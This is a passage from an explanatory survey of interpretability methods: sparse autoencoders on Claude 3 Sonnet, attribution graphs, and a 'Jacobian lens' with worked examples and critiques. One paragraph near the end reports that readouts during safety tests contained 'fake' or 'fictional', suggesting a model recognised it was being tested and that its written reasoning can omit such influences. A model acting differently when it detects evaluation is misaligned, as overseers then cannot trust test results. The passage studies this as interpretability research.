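
### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that describes another network's activations with a short list of active "features". A feature here is a direction in the space of activations and not part of the input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction of an activation vector x as

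x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, and b, cᵢ, dᵢ and eᵢ are learned. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time.

Suppose that x is (3, 4), b is zero and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Activating the first two features at 3 and 4 reconstructs x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Activating only the third at 5 also reconstructs x exactly, with a smaller penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third. With λ = 1, the best choice is to activate it at 4.5. This reconstructs x as (2.7, 3.6), with a total loss of 4.75, so even the best solution leaves some error.

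Templeton and colleagues applied the method halfway through the network of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, in images as well as text, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Changing the strength of such features altered Claude's output in ways consistent with their labels.

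The labels are approximate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum critique, argues that most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also report that the feature activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a label fitted the text on which a feature was active, so on the producer axis, part of the explanation comes from another model.

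Whether the object is Claude or the autoencoder depends on the claim. The directions lie in Claude's activation space, but so does any list of numbers of the right length, and the autoencoder's training determines which directions researchers examine. Researchers who say only that feature i is active on certain text are describing the autoencoder's response to Claude's activations. If they say that Claude uses the direction to represent the bridge, their claim is about Claude, and they need to change Claude's activations to test it.

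Tests on random networks show why the difference matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose parameters were random. An automated measure of how easily the features could be labelled gave similar scores for random and trained models. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bridge" even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. Like the randomisation tests for saliency maps, this experiment shows that a readable result is not by itself evidence of learned computation.

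Autoencoder features also gave no consistent advantage over a simpler method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. The paper compared classifiers trained on these features with classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, including in conditions where the features might have been expected to help, such as scarce or noisy data.

One reply is that the comparison tests the wrong use of autoencoders. Peng and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that someone who already has labelled examples of a concept hardly needs an autoencoder. It is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a classifier cannot do without labels. The result for random networks also counts more directly against the automated score than against every feature in a trained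 model, because features can be equally readable in both and still affect the output differently. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the defence of autoencoders depend on whether their discoveries hold up in further tests, not on how readable the features are.

To classify autoencoders, the calculation axis needs a value for fitting a model to activations. This differs from fitting a surrogate because an autoencoder doesn't imitate the model's outputs. The same value would also cover TCAV's linear classifier, which the earlier list left out. The object for autoencoders could be listed as "activations; directions chosen by an auxiliary network". Training an autoencoder directly ensures only a form of fidelity to activations, so a claim of causal correspondence with Claude's computation needs separate support.

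### CNIL's account of the Anthropic study

In their survey of techniques, Berkouk and colleagues call the autoencoder a "toy model" and write that it "captures 65% of Claude's behavior". But Templeton and colleagues found that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations at one point in the network, which is not a percentage of behaviour.

The share of variance that a reconstruction explains can differ greatly from the share of the model's behaviour that it preserves. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, with variances of 65 and 35, and an autoencoder reconstructs the first perfectly and misses the second. The reconstruction explains 65% of the variance, but it preserves all of the behaviour if the model's answer depends only on the first part, and none if the answer depends only on the second. Measuring behaviour would mean putting the reconstructed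 activations back into Claude and comparing the outputs.

In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Berkouk and colleagues are right that the proportion of Claude's own features among these is unknown, and Templeton and colleagues say that their collection is incomplete.

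"Toy model" is also a misleading name for the autoencoder, because it suggests a small imitation of Claude. The autoencoder takes in activations from one place and returns an approximation of them, so it cannot answer a prompt. Templeton and colleagues use "Toy Models" as the short name for an earlier paper on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Berkouk and colleagues' description, a new model that reproduces how the original works, better fits Anthropic's later research on attribution graphs.

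### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a language model produced one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately between the attention layers. The replacement consists of sparse features, but these predict what the MLP layers will output instead of reconstructing their own input.
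2. For one prompt, the program keeps the attention weights that the original model used. It also adds an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, so the final output matches exactly.
3. It calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. With the attention weights fixed, these contributions are linear and add up.
4. It removes the weakest features and connections, and people label and group the rest.

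In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph includes features for Texas, which connect Dallas with the answer. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.6 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin". It then contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to that feature. If other features contribute 0.5 and the error terms 0.3, the total is 2, and the graph leaves the error terms' share, 15%, unexplained.

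The error terms force the outputs to match, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Without these corrections, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". An attention heat map, by contrast, shows which tokens the model attended to but not what information it took from them.

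The researchers therefore checked the graphs by intervening on the original model. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the original model uses an intermediate step about the state. However, the evidence covers only the connections that the researchers tested, and another graph might pass the same tests, as the work on alternative circuits suggests.

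Attribution graphs fit the existing axes if each axis can hold several values. The calculation fits a surrogate, called the replacement model, and then differentiates it. The method reads the original model's activations and returns the replacement model's features and the connections between them. The criterion is causal correspondence with the original. LIME also uses a surrogate to explain another model, but its surrogate only has to match outputs near one input, while an attribution graph is meant to describe intermediate steps. The entry for the object should identify the network that contains the returned parts, because readers might otherwise mistake a connection in the replacement model for one found in the original, such as Claude.

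### The Jacobian lens

A method from 2026 examines internal representations without training an auxiliary network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes to an activation at layer ℓ affect the final layer. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

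J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the program multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J_ℓ and gives unintelligible results in earlier layers.

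Averaging over prompts separates a model's general tendency to output a word from its use of an activation in one context. Suppose a small change along one direction raises the score of "bug" by 2 in half of the prompts and has no effect in the rest, so its average effect is 1. A change along another direction raises the score by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, so its average effect is 0. The lens associates only the first direction with "bug", although the second affects the word's score in every prompt and the first in only half.

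When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. Gurnee and colleagues also changed such representations, for example by swapping the activation's components along the directions for two words. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in this part of the model, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When these representations were blocked, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning.

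The lens can reveal things that written reasoning omits. In some safety tests, the readout contained "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could expose harmful behaviour. But the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Both the lens and the written reasoning could miss an influence that the model is not disposed to put into words.

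Outsiders can try the method on other models, which partly answers CNIL's complaint that nobody can reproduce Anthropic's findings on a closed model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for instance, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The lens is the easiest of these methods to place. It calculates derivatives and averages them over prompts, much as SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an input. It takes activations and returns words, so the object axis needs "words" as a new kind of result but no new kind of thing to inspect. The definition ensures only that a readout reflects average effects on the output, while the swapping and blocking experiments test causal correspondence. The lens also differs from two of the other methods on the producer axis. A fixed calculation selects its words from the model's vocabulary, whereas people or another model must name an autoencoder's features,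 and the model itself generates the words in written reasoning.
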